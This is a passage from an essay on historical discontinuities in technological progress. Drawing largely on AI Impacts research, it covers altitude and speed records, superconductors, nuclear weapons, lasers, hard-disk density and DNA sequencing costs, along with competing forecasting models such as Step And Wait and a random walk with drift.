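Grace thinks Cyrus West Field may have brought forward fast transatlantic communication by years. Field led all five attempts to lay a cable and kept raising money after the failures. A later cable would have changed the size of the jumps very little, because ships were improving slowly. Better cables followed about thirty and sixty years after the 1866 one, but AI Impacts found no further discontinuity by 1929, when its series ends. The lasting effect on this metric was mostly a jump in level.

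### Balloons, the Paris Gun and rockets

Altitude records had no minimum height, whereas a record for crossing an ocean required covering its full width. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) counts any object that people sent upwards, even debris from an exploding gunpowder store, which may have reached 2,500 metres in 1280. Hot-air balloons with people aboard started far below this in 1783, at 24 metres. Within three and a half months, balloons had reached 2,700 metres.

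Balloons then reached 4,000 metres in 1784 and 7,280 metres in 1803. AI Impacts puts these flights about 1,000 and 1,700 years ahead of the earlier trend, but that trend is very uncertain, since kites may have flown one or two kilometres high. Growth in record height slowed to about 0.8% a year from 1803 to 1914.

Shells fired from guns stayed well below the balloon altitude record until around 1900. In 1914 a German naval gun fired to an altitude of about 17 km, and in 1918 the Paris Gun reached 42.3 km, 227 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts searched for other guns and thought it might have missed some. But even if the gain had come in equal steps over the four years, each year would have added more than fifty years of progress at the earlier rate.

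A new growth rate explains little of this jump. From the Paris Gun to the first record-setting V-2 in 1942, the record height rose by 1.7 km a year, about 16 times the rate before 1914. If that pace had begun in 1914, it would account for about 62 of the jump's 227 years of progress. Even this estimate is too high, since the later gain came from rockets rather than better guns.

The gun's purpose explains more. The Germans wanted to frighten Parisians from about 75 miles away, and they accepted a small payload, poor accuracy and barrels that wore out quickly. The height its shells reached was only a by-product of the gun's range. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time without being worth building.

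The gun did affect later growth indirectly. The Treaty of Versailles banned it, and in the 1930s the German army became interested in rockets as a replacement. That interest led to the V-2, which reached 85 km in 1942 and 175 km in 1944. AI Impacts counts these as discontinuities of 120 and 11 years. By 1957 the R-7 had reached perhaps 1,340 km, so record height had grown by about 20% a year since 1942, compared with 1.4% a year between 1783 and 1914.

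In October 1957 the astronomer Fritz Zwicky used a rocket and explosive charges to launch centimetre-sized pellets out of Earth's gravity. AI Impacts estimates that they were 864,000 km away after a day, over 600 times as far as any earlier object. This was 35 years ahead of the fast exponential trend in rockets.

Much of this jump comes from the way height depends on speed. If an object leaves Earth vertically at speed v, and air resistance is ignored, its greatest height is

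h = Rv² ÷ (w² − v²)

R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and w is the escape speed, 11.2 km a second. At half the escape speed, an object reaches about 2,100 km. At 90% it reaches 27,000 km, and at 99%, 314,000 km. At the escape speed, its height has no limit. So steady growth in rocket speed must produce explosive growth in altitude as rockets approach the escape speed. The pellets needed only about three times the speed that would lift an object to 1,340 km.

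Once an object has escaped, the altitude record can grow without any new technology. The space probe Pioneer 10 began its journey out of the solar system in 1973, and Voyager 1 overtook it in 1998. Voyager 1 sets a new record every second, but these records don't measure progress in rockets since its launch.

Rocket aircraft raised the altitude record for people from 24 km in 1951 to 51 km in 1961, and then Yuri Gagarin reached 327 km in April 1961. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) puts Gagarin's flight 23 years ahead of the trend for rocket aircraft, but only 5 years ahead of the trend for the newest of them, the X-15. AI Impacts preferred the longer trend because the X-15 had set only two records before Gagarin's flight, one of them just two weeks earlier.

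Gagarin's flight is also a case of threshold entry. In 1942 the V-2 went higher than any person had, and Gagarin flew on a version of the R-7. Large rockets took nearly two decades to become safe enough to carry people, which they had to do before they could enter this series.

Crewed flights reached an altitude of 1,369 km in 1966, and in 1968 Apollo 8 went to the Moon, about 377,000 km away. AI Impacts calculates that Apollo 8 was only 5 years ahead of the trend in the three records from 1964 to 1966, but 19 years ahead if the trend also includes Gagarin's flight. Apollo 13 went slightly further in 1970, and nobody broke its record for at least half a century. The Moon was the only reachable destination at that distance, so the next large gain required a reason to go much further.

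### The long standstills

The speed records also stopped growing. The next table gives average yearly gains before and after each break, calculated from the record speeds.

| Record | Before the break | First period afterwards | Next period | Last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed | 1.8 mph (1939–64) | 164 mph (1964–65) | 5 mph (1965–97) | 1997 |
| Airspeed | 16 mph (1903–55) | 103 mph (1956–65) | 11 mph (1965–76) | 1976 |
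| Passengers across the Atlantic | 0.22 knots (1841–1909) | 6.9 knots (1919–45) | 44 knots (1945–74) | 1974 |

The fast period lasted about a year for land speed, nine years for airspeed after the Delta 2, and 55 years for Atlantic crossings. An SR-71 set the last official airspeed record, 2,193 mph, in July 1976, and that record has stood for fifty years.

In 1956, the right forecast for the airspeed record depended on how far ahead the forecaster was looking. A forecast that assumed a one-time jump in level, followed by growth of 16 mph a year from the new base, would have given 1,276 mph for May 1965, when the actual record was 2,070 mph. For December 2026, the same method gives about 2,250 mph, close to the actual record of 2,193 mph. Growth of 103 mph a year from 1956 to December 2026 would have taken the record to about 8,400 mph.

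The airspeed record probably stopped rising because there was little use for a faster aircraft that could take off by itself, especially once missiles could deliver weapons much faster. Physical limits were not the main reason. The X-15, which a larger aircraft carried aloft, flew at 4,519 mph in 1967, more than twice the present official record.

AI Impacts also observes that the speed record for Atlantic crossings improved gradually when liner companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial speed title. In the age of flight, people seem to have cared less about the record, and it improved in larger, less regular steps. The captain who set the 1979 record for subsonic airliners apparently had not planned it long in advance.

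Missiles have less room to get faster. At about 15,400 knots, an object just above the atmosphere would stay in orbit instead of falling back to its target. The R-7's estimated 10,000 knots was already about two-thirds of that speed, so speeds in the series could not have kept rising for long at the rate they did when rockets entered it.

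## Do newly discovered physical effects bring one jump or faster progress?

New physical effects have brought jumps in some metrics and faster growth in others. The record temperature for superconductors jumped in 1987 and then rose quickly for about six years. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power per weight that no plausible change in growth rate could explain. Light intensity grew extremely fast once physicists had lasers, but the arrival of the laser doesn't appear as a jump in the trend.

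### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. For mercury, the first known superconductor, this is 4.2 kelvin (K), or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. By 1973 the record had risen slowly to 23 K, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 K. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 K. A related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 K the next year.

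AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) puts YBa2Cu3O7 140 years ahead of trend and reports that the growth rate rose from 0.41 to 5.7 K a year. One year at the new rate would put the record only 5.7 ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 13 years ahead, so the other 127 years, or about 52 K, are a jump. Grace, by contrast, calls this a striking case of a new technology bringing a new rate of progress more than a jump.

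The rate of 5.7 K a year matches a line from 35 K in 1986 to about 200 K in 2015, so it includes both the jump and a later material that superconducts only under high pressure. Without these, the record rose from 93 K in 1987 to 133 K in 1993, or 6.7 K a year, which would account for 15 years of the 140-year lead. Growth measured over a shorter period could account for more. According to Grace, the record had reached about 125 K by 1988, and growth of 32 K a year would account for 77 years. Even on that generous assumption, nearly half of the lead is a jump.

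Whether the faster growth lasted depends on which materials count. High pressure can raise the temperature at which a material superconducts, but it also makes the material very hard to use. The table lists some of the main records.

| Year | Material | Temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | LaBaCuO4 | 35 K | normal |
| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7 | 93 K | normal |
| 1993 | Hg1223, a ceramic containing mercury | 133 K | normal |
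| 1994 | Hg1223 | 164 K | high |
| 2015 | hydrogen and sulphur | 203 K | high |
| 2019 | LaH10 | 250–260 K | high |
| 2025 | LaSc2H24 | 298 K | high |
| 2026 | Hg1223, after treatment | 151 K | normal |

The record superconducting temperature at normal pressure did not change for more than thirty years after 1993. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, raised it by 18 K. They squeezed a crystal of Hg1223 to about 190,000 times atmospheric pressure, which raised its superconducting temperature to 158 K. Then they cooled it to 4.2 K and quickly released the pressure, and the crystal kept most of the improvement. The altered material is not very stable. One sample's superconducting temperature fell from 147 K to 143 K after the sample warmed to room temperature. If only stable materials count, the record is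 still 133 K.

From 1993 to 2026, the normal-pressure record rose by an average of 0.55 K a year, slightly faster than the 0.41 K a year before YBa2Cu3O7. A forecaster in 1987 who expected a single jump followed by growth at the old rate would have predicted 109 K for 2026, while one who expected growth of 5.7 K a year would have predicted 315 K. The actual record is 151 K, much closer to the first forecast.

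The faster growth seems to have lasted if high-pressure materials are included. At 5.7 K a year, the record temperature for superconductivity would have risen from 203 K in 2015 to 260 K by 2025. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) reached 298 K (25°C) at about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure, in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*.

But most of this later growth came from a different family of materials, the hydrogen-rich compounds that hold the recent high-pressure records. According to Song and colleagues, progress on these was slow for decades because nobody knew which compounds to make, until researchers developed methods for predicting crystal structures. Theorists proposed one such compound, CaH6, in 2012, and experimenters confirmed it a decade later. Theorists also predicted LaSc2H24 before anyone made it. The single growth rate since 1986 therefore combines two separate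 discoveries, and a forecaster who knew only about YBa2Cu3O7 had no particular reason to expect the second.

### Nuclear weapons

Engineers can compare explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of each. By this measure, explosives improved from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years. In 1945 the Fat Man bomb reached about 4,500.

That is two doublings in a thousand years, followed by eleven in a single step. At the old pace, eleven doublings would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, which uses more exact figures, puts the bomb about 7,000 years ahead of trend. The bomb is still more than 3,000 years ahead if the trend is linear, or if it is exponential and leaves out early gunpowder.

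The last chemical explosives in the data date from about 1942, so faster growth would have had only three years to produce nuclear weapons' lead. Explosive power per weight would have had to increase thirteenfold every year, a growth rate more than 2,000 times as high as before. Three more years at that pace would have brought bombs to ten million times the power of TNT per weight, close to all the energy that nuclear fuel contains. There were also no explosives of intermediate power. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, while nuclear weapons split their nuclei, and AI Impacts attributes the jump to the huge gap between the energies these processes release.

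Another possible cause is the chain reaction, which needs a minimum amount of material to sustain itself. This makes a very small bomb impossible, but designers could have started with a much heavier one. If the first bomb had weighed a hundred times as much as Fat Man for the same explosion, its power per weight would have been 45 times that of TNT, still more than 2,000 years ahead of the old trend.

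Bombs kept improving after 1945. According to Korzekwa, the first bombs needed large aircraft to deliver about 20 kilotons, but within ten years designers could fit a 15-kiloton weapon into an artillery shell. Nuclear weapons therefore brought both a jump and rapid progress afterwards, but the later progress explains almost none of the jump.

There was no clear jump in cost. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to make for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 with development costs included. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500 at 1920 prices, but that leaves out casings and other parts, so conventional bombs may have cost considerably more than this.

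A very rough estimate of the cost under American plans from 2013 is $400 per ton. If that is about right, the cost fell by around 5% a year after 1946. We can't tell whether that was a change in growth rate, because there is no good price series from before the war. But cost, which did not jump when the bomb first appeared, may have been the metric that improved steadily for decades.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests why cost might change more smoothly than power per weight. People care a lot about cost, so they search hard for small improvements and find them. The nuclear case only weakly supports this idea, since nobody before the late 1930s could have chosen between a nuclear and a conventional bomb based on cost.

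### Argon flashes and lasers

Light intensity is the power a light source delivers per unit area. For most of history, focused sunlight was the most intense light people could produce. By 1936 the mercury arc lamp, which sends an electric current through gas, held the record. In 1943 Manhattan Project scientists needed very bright flashes to photograph explosions. They surrounded high explosive with argon, and the shock wave heated the gas to about 25,000 K, compared with only about 5,000 K in arc lamps.

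AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* puts the argon flash about 1,000 years ahead of trend. Grace did not consider this discontinuity robust. The researchers had only a rough idea of how intensity had grown before 1936 and had not looked closely at how arc lamps developed.

Light intensity grew by an average of about 0.5% a year before the argon flash and, by Grace's figure, 90% a year over the next 65 years. AI Impacts gives the later rate as 190%, but this is probably a mistake, because growth at that rate would multiply intensity by about 10^30 over 65 years, and modern lasers are about 10^16 times as intense as an argon flash.

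The argon flash was probably a real jump in an old technology, even though faster growth could numerically account for its whole lead. The old growth rates imply that the flash was between ten and sixty times as intense as the lamp of 1936, and at 90% a year, intensity would grow almost ninetyfold in the seven years between them. But the later growth came from lasers, which did not exist until 1960 and work in a completely different way. Light sources that rely on heat have barely improved since the argon flash. The formula for splitting a discontinuity therefore probably gives the wrong answer here, because it treats growth from the next technology as if it had already begun.

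Lasers improved so fast because they avoid the main limit on hot light sources, which can only become brighter by becoming hotter. A laser stores energy in a material and uses it to amplify light in an orderly way, so engineers can concentrate the light into very short pulses and onto very small spots. For the first fifteen years, the record doubled about every four months.

That makes about 45 doublings by 1975. The total gain from the argon flash to modern lasers is only about 53 doublings, so growth must have slowed greatly after 1975. The average of 90% a year combines three periods: little progress that we know of from 1943 to 1960, very fast growth until about 1975, and slower growth since.

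The first laser doesn't count as a discontinuity, partly because of the argon flash. For the years after 1943, AI Impacts measured progress from the arc lamp of 1936, so the new trend included the flash's sudden gain. Extended to 1960, that trend predicts light at least a few hundred times as intense as the flash. A laser could therefore have been a very large leap and still fallen within ten years of the trend.

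Hardly anyone was trying to maximise light intensity, which may be why the argon flash and the laser both came late. Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, said that some people understood all the necessary physics by 1930. If physicists had built a laser then, the record might have gone straight from arc lamps to lasers, skipping the argon flash.

### Why progress speeds up after a new method

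Korzekwa, who did most of the research on light intensity, noticed that among the major advances AI Impacts had studied, the first version of a technology is nearly always poor. Alcock and Brown only just managed to cross the Atlantic, for example, and the first laser had little practical use. Korzekwa also noticed that after the first version, progress on many metrics is faster than it was before the new method, even in percentage terms.

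The poor start is partly deliberate, because someone trying to do a thing for the first time concentrates on the one or two qualities that matter most and sacrifices the rest. For example, a bomber can give up its bombs to gain the range it needs to fly across the ocean. Theodore Maiman built the first laser while competitors were working on designs that had clearer uses but were harder to get right.

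A poor first version leaves many easy improvements untried. People also learn the technology's flaws more quickly once they are making and using it. Korzekwa compares this to experience curves in manufacturing, which show how cost or production time falls as a factory makes more units.

Easy improvements and learning explain a burst of progress better than they explain a permanently higher growth rate. Suppose a product's cost falls by 20% each time the total number ever made doubles, and a factory makes the same number every year. The total doubles during the second year, so cost falls by 20%. In the eleventh year, the total rises by only 10%, and cost falls by about 3%. Learning can keep cutting costs at the early pace only if production keeps growing quickly. Korzekwa was unsure whether easy improvements and learning could explain increases that lasted for many decades, such as those in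 telecommunications and steamship travel.

Korzekwa calls computer hardware an obvious counterexample, since its progress stayed remarkably smooth through major changes in the underlying technology. The examples are also a biased sample. When a reader objected that most of them came from AI Impacts' search for jumps, Korzekwa said this was basically right, though a few of the advances, including penicillin, had turned out not to be discontinuities.

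Korzekwa also found that progress had often begun to speed up before a major advance. Argon flashes came 17 years before lasers, and even nuclear weapons followed a notable improvement in chemical explosives a few years earlier. But many metrics were accelerating between about 1700 and 1950 anyway, and on a curve that keeps getting steeper, an advance at any point would follow the fastest progress so far. Korzekwa thought this might explain the whole pattern but was not entirely convinced.

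The same objection applies to faster progress after an advance, since growth is also faster after any point on such a curve. The objection is weaker for lasers and superconductors, which both arrived after 1950, when the general acceleration had apparently ended. Their growth rates changed by factors of more than ten within a few years, and general acceleration would not explain why progress slowed again so soon.

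Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the pattern of poor first versions. Korzekwa argues that this is because each attempt was so expensive. The uranium in one early bomb cost about a billion dollars, so the designers had a strong reason to solve the practical problems before building anything. Laser experiments were cheap, so an inventor lost little money by building a weak first laser. If this is right, expensive trials should tend to produce jumps, because much of the improvement happens on paper before the first entry in the record, whereas cheap trials should produce a modest first entry followed by rapid growth.

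One reader disagreed, arguing that physics alone explains the nuclear jump. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima was a simple, inefficient device with hardly any moving parts, yet it was far more powerful than any conventional bomb. Korzekwa called this a fair point but replied that lasers had at least as large an advantage in basic physics, and the first one was still not very useful. The reader has the stronger case on explosive power per weight, since even a bomb a hundred times heavier would have been a huge leap. Korzekwa's argument better explains why the first bomb was already a usable weapon.

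### The effect of investment

The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that by the time physicists discovered nuclear weapons were possible, they were already worth building. If people had known earlier, they might have started when building them was barely worthwhile and spent more gradually. Instead, the American government began spending heavily almost as soon as it realised a bomb was feasible.

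Readers of Sempere's review of technologies disagreed about whether a leap caused by such a surge in spending is a technological discontinuity. Their example was GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. One reader argued that its developers had mostly spent more to move further along a known relationship between model size and performance, and wanted to keep jumps in spending separate from jumps in technology because spending can be modelled and forecast separately. Another replied that only the metric and the time taken should matter, whatever the developers had expected or intended. A third pointed out that several of AI Impacts' discontinuities had come from sudden investment.

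The cause of a jump doesn't affect how it is measured, since the record looks the same either way, but it matters a great deal for forecasting what comes next. If progress depends on spending, a single burst of money brings forward several years of gains, after which the metric continues at its old rate. A lasting increase in spending can keep growth faster for as long as the money and the opportunities last. After the first lasers, for instance, many more researchers began working on them, and the record kept rising.

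The size of a spending jump, measured in years ahead of trend, also depends on how quickly spending was already growing. The reader who wanted to separate the two kinds of jump imagined a secret American AI project costing a trillion dollars when the largest projects cost about $100 million. The computing power used to train AI was then growing so quickly that this ten-thousandfold increase would have been slightly less than four years ahead of trend, too little to count as a discontinuity. In a field where spending grew by 5% a year, the same increase would be almost 190 years ahead.

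## What do regularly measured technologies show?

Technologies measured at least once a year have had sharp changes in growth rate, mostly without a discontinuity. Hard-disk density began growing about twice as fast around 1991, and the cost of sequencing DNA began falling several times as fast in late 2007. The fast period lasted about twelve years for disks and four for sequencing. Researchers who study many such series disagree about whether progress normally comes in sudden steps separated by long waits or is steady with random variation.

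### Hard disks

A hard disk stores data as tiny magnetised areas on a spinning disk. The number of bits that fit in a square inch, called areal density, largely determines a drive's capacity and its cost per gigabyte. The first drive, which IBM introduced in 1956, held 2,000 bits per square inch. By 2014 the figure was a trillion, according to *2014*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's online history of storage.

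The growth rates in this table follow from the densities at the start and end of each period.

| Period | Density, bits per square inch | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–71 | 2,000 to 780,000 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| 1971–90 | 780,000 to 107 million | 30% | 2.7 years |
| 1991–2000 | 132 million to about 10 billion | 62% | 1.4 years |
| 2000–03 | about 10 billion to 70 billion | 91% | 1.1 years |
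| 2003–10 | 70 billion to 500 billion | 32% | 2.5 years |
| 2010–14 | 500 billion to 1 trillion | 19% | 4.0 years |

The fast period began with a better read head, the part that senses the magnetised areas. In 1990, IBM's Sawmill drive introduced the magnetoresistive head, whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field (Computer History Museum, *1990*). A more sensitive version, the giant magnetoresistive head, followed in 1997. Grochowski and Halem's *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems* (2003) links these heads to rises in the growth rate from 25% to 60% and then to 100% a year.

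The growth rate of density changed, but density did not clearly jump when the first of these heads arrived. Sawmill was about three years ahead of a trend of 25% annual growth from 1971, and exactly on a trend of 30%. IBM's Corsair drive, a year later, was only 23% denser than Sawmill.

The new head was only one cause. In 2000 Thompson and Best, in *The future of magnetic data storage technology*, also credited stronger competition and a shift to smaller drives, which took less time to design. They suggested that growth was unusually fast because IBM chose to compete mainly through technology. Without IBM, other companies might have focused on making drives cheaply.

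With sparser data, the same change in growth rate would have looked like a jump. Someone who had measured density only in 1991 and 2003 would have put the 2003 drives 12 years ahead of a 30% trend, or 16 years ahead of a 25% trend, and either would count as a discontinuity. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, make a similar point about missing data in fast-improving fields. They treat the giant magnetoresistive head as a break in the knowledge behind magnetic storage, but argue that nobody has shown a statistically reliable jump in the performance of any technology. That claim seems too strong for nuclear weapons, but it fits hard disks well.

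The new growth rate predicted the next several years well. In 1995 Mark Kryder, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said density could reach 10 billion bits per square inch by 2001 if it kept growing by 60% a year (APS News, *Researchers Explore Alternatives for Future Data Storage*, 1995). Drives reached about that density in 2000. If density had grown by 30% a year from 1991, it would have been below 2 billion bits per square inch in 2001.

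Thompson and Best expected growth in storage density to slow because of a physical limit. To quadruple density, engineers halve every dimension, which cuts the volume of each magnetic grain to an eighth. The energy that keeps the grain magnetised in one direction falls by the same factor. If a grain becomes too small, ordinary heat can reverse its magnetisation and erase the data. Thompson and Best expected this to begin at about 40 billion bits per square inch, and thought engineers could push the limit to between 100 and 200 billion within five years.

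Growth did slow at roughly that density. In 2005 Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* gave the density as 100 billion bits per square inch, so the trend became known as a law near the end of its fastest period. Engineers then got past the limit by magnetising the material at right angles to the disk's surface. But growth had fallen to 30–40% a year by the time density reached about 300 billion bits per square inch, according to the IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording*. Tom's Hardware puts density above 500 billion in 2010, so growth from then until 2014 was at most 19% a year.

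A forecaster who extended the 100% growth rate from 2003 would have expected more than 140 trillion bits per square inch in 2014, over a hundred times the actual figure. Prices also began to fall more slowly. Grochowski and Halem calculated that density growth of 60% a year would cut the price of storage by 37% a year, and that growth of 100% would cut it by 50%. The Register (2014) reported that David Rosenthal, who writes about long-term data storage, had warned that the price decline was slowing and that people could no longer assume storage would become almost free.

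### The cost of sequencing a genome

Sequencing means reading the order of the chemical units, or bases, in DNA. In 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) began collecting costs from the sequencing centres it funds, at first twice a year and later every three months. This table uses the costs listed in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

| Period | Cost per human genome | Fall per year | Halving time |
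|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001 – Oct 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 35% | 20 months |
| Oct 2007 – Oct 2008 | $7.1 million to $343,000 | 95% | 2.7 months |
| Oct 2008 – Oct 2011 | $343,000 to $7,700 | 72% | 6.6 months |
| Oct 2011 – Apr 2015 | $7,700 to $4,200 | 16% | 4 years |
| Apr – July 2015 | $4,200 to $1,360 | 68% in three months | – |
| July 2015 – May 2022 | $1,360 to about $550 | 12% | 5 years |

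The series ends in May 2022. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023), which republishes NHGRI data, has no later figures. The costs are not adjusted for inflation.

The break around 2008 came from new machines. The costs until October 2007 are for an older method that reads DNA in fairly long pieces, and the costs from January 2008 are for "second-generation" machines, which read much shorter pieces far more cheaply.

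The size of the initial drop depends on the metric. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of reading a million bases fell by a factor of 26, from $397 to $15. The cost of a whole genome fell by a factor of only five, because each genome now needed five times as much reading. The newer machines read shorter pieces, which are harder to fit together, so a centre has to read each part of the genome more times. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* assumes six readings for the old method, ten for the machines used in the January 2008 figures, and thirty for most later machines.

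No quarterly reading was a discontinuity, even during this period. The first drop in genome cost was less than two years ahead of the trend from 2001 to 2007, and the largest drop in the cost per million bases was about four years ahead. But if NHGRI had reported only in October 2007 and October 2011, the 2011 figure would have been 12 years ahead of trend.

The drop in genome sequencing costs was a rate change over a few years, since costs fell very fast through sixteen quarterly reports, but over two decades it looks more like a level jump that took four years. In October 2011, sequencing a genome cost 168 times less than the old trend predicted. By May 2022, the old trend would have reached about $14,400, and the actual cost was only 26 times lower. The lead over the old trend shrank from 12 years to less than 8 because costs fell more slowly between those dates than they had before 2007.

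Delays in counting the new machines may have made the break sharper. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say that NHGRI often collected figures on new machines before centres used them in production, but did not include second-generation machines in the cost curve until 2008. This resembles threshold entry, in which a technology has time to improve before it qualifies for the series.

The drop in 2015 is the cleanest level jump in the series. It came with another new machine, Illumina's X Ten, and costs then went back to falling slowly. The drop put costs about six years ahead of the slow trend since 2011, which is too little to count as a discontinuity. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's list shows a cost of $4,046 for May 2016, which would mean the gain briefly disappeared. This is probably a mistake, since their cost per million bases for the same month implies about $1,200.

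### Processors and telecommunications

The growth rate of single-processor computer speed changed without a jump in speed. Speed rose very quickly until the early 2000s, when chipmakers could no longer raise clock speeds much without overheating the chip. They began to put several processors on each chip instead. Single processors kept getting faster, but more slowly, and the earlier growth rate has not returned in more than twenty years. Growth in a computer's total speed slowed less for tasks that can be split among its processors.

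Long-distance communication is the smoothest of these cases. AI Impacts looked at three series and found no discontinuity of more than ten years in any of them:

- data rate multiplied by distance for all telecommunications technologies, from 1840 to 2015
- the same measure for optical fibre alone, from 1975 to 2000
- the total capacity of cables across the Atlantic, from 1956 to 2018

The transatlantic cables in the third series were copper before 1980 and optical fibre afterwards, but even this complete change of technology did not produce a discontinuity. Capacity across the Atlantic is also a very different metric from the speed of one message, which jumped with the first telegraph cables. By 1956 cables had crossed the Atlantic for almost a century, and engineers could add capacity with each new one.

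Fast-growing technologies have few discontinuities partly because ten years of progress is a very large gain for them. A metric growing 30% a year needs a 14-fold jump to be ten years ahead, and one growing 60% a year needs a 110-fold jump. The lack of discontinuities in disks, sequencing and telecommunications therefore doesn't show that new products brought only small improvements.

### Steps and waits

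In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis published a study of 14 technologies in four markets. They found that performance stayed flat for long periods and then rose sharply. This contradicted a popular theory that each technology follows an S-curve, with slow progress at first, then fast, then slow again. For example, they describe how gas-discharge lighting stagnated while a rival, arc-discharge lighting, improved every few years and overtook it. After almost twenty years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again.

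Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this finding into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. They collected 804 yearly observations on 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, such as pixels per square inch for monitors.

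The model makes two predictions, the size of the next step and the wait before it:

expected step = M·a·x

expected wait = K·b·z

M and K are the same for all technologies, a and b are specific to each one, and x and z adjust for other information, such as the number of competing technologies. A technology with few past steps gets values of a and b close to those of the others, so the model can forecast even a new technology. The long-run growth rate is the average step divided by the average wait, with steps measured in natural logarithms.

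The size and frequency of steps differed greatly between technologies. By the model's estimates, an average step in magnetic storage is about 42% and comes after a wait of 1.25 years. An average step in optical storage more than triples density but comes after a wait of almost eleven years. Incandescent bulbs improve by 12% about every twenty years. Newer technologies tended to have larger steps and shorter waits, while technologies with more competitors had smaller steps and longer waits.

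The researchers fitted the model to earlier data and then forecast the years 2005 to 2009. The table gives the median error for some of the methods they compared, on a logarithmic scale where 0.20 is an error of about 22%. The last column includes the other information about each technology.

| Forecast | Error using past performance only | Error with other information |
|---|---|---|
| Step and wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
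| No change for five years | 0.24 | – |
| S-curve (logistic) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Exponential growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Step And Wait had the lowest error, but a forecast of no change came close and beat every smooth curve that used only past performance. As a share of the technology's level, the error was 6% for the no-change forecast, 5% for Step And Wait using only past performance, and 7% for Step And Wait with other information added.

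The success of the no-change forecast supports the claim that long waits are common. It is weaker evidence for the step-and-wait model, because a forecaster could do almost as well without predicting any steps. Also, all the forecasts cover the same five years, so a few unusual years could have affected many technologies at once.

### Steady progress with random shocks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, reach a different conclusion from data on costs. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Their model is a random walk with drift:

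y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is its average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock shifts y permanently, but the growth rate μ never changes.

Solar panels show how such a process can produce breaks by chance. Their cost fell by about 10% a year, with μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. Suppose a researcher measures the average rate over five years and then over the next five. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

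0.15 × √(2 ÷ 5) = 0.095

which is almost as large as the true rate. In about three cases out of ten, the two averages will differ by at least 0.10, even though the true rate is constant. A researcher could easily take this for a rate change. Farmer and Lafond also found that a good year tends to follow another good year. With the strength of this effect that best fits their data, the share rises to about four in ten.

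Random shocks rarely produce a ten-year discontinuity in a single year. For solar panels, this would take a shock almost seven times the usual size. But shocks accumulate between measurements. If the same technology were measured only every fifty years, each new reading would have about a one-in-six chance of being ten or more years ahead of trend, even without any jump or change in growth rate.

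Farmer and Lafond tested the model by pretending to stand in a past year and forecasting costs that they already knew. They made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each from only six yearly costs. If the shocks are independent, the average squared error, in units of the estimated K², should be

[(m − 1) ÷ (m − 3)] × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of past yearly changes and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from the accumulation of new shocks, and the τ²/m term from errors in estimating the drift. The first factor allows for uncertainty about K. With m = 5, the typical error is 4.5 times K after five years and 14 times K after twenty.

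The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, but they grew with time as predicted. A version of the model in which good years tend to follow good years matched the errors well for forecasts of almost every length.

In the test, forecast errors fell as Farmer and Lafond increased m from 4 to 16. If growth rates changed often, old data would be misleading, and forecasts based on only the last few years would have done best. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear breaks in their data, but conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts.

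This conclusion depends on the sample. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals, and many series cover only ten to twenty years. A break that happens once in fifty years would rarely appear in series this short. Long-range forecasts also tended to be too optimistic, which could mean that growth often slows eventually, as it did for disks and sequencing. But the evidence for this bias is weak, because few series were long enough to test it.

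DNA sequencing is a clear exception to constant drift. From 2001 to 2007, the logarithm of genome cost fell by an average of 0.43 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.18. In the year to October 2008 it fell by 3.04, about 14 standard deviations more than average. Shocks of the size seen before 2007 could not plausibly have caused this. Farmer and Lafond estimate K for sequencing at 0.83, but their data include the years after the break, which make such large changes look normal.

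Production data does not usually solve the problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product companies have made. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Why the two groups see different patterns

Sood and colleagues tracked the performance of the best product on sale, while Farmer and Lafond mostly tracked costs. If a company sold a printer with the same maximum resolution for five years but made it more cheaply each year, the first measure would stay flat while the second improved steadily.

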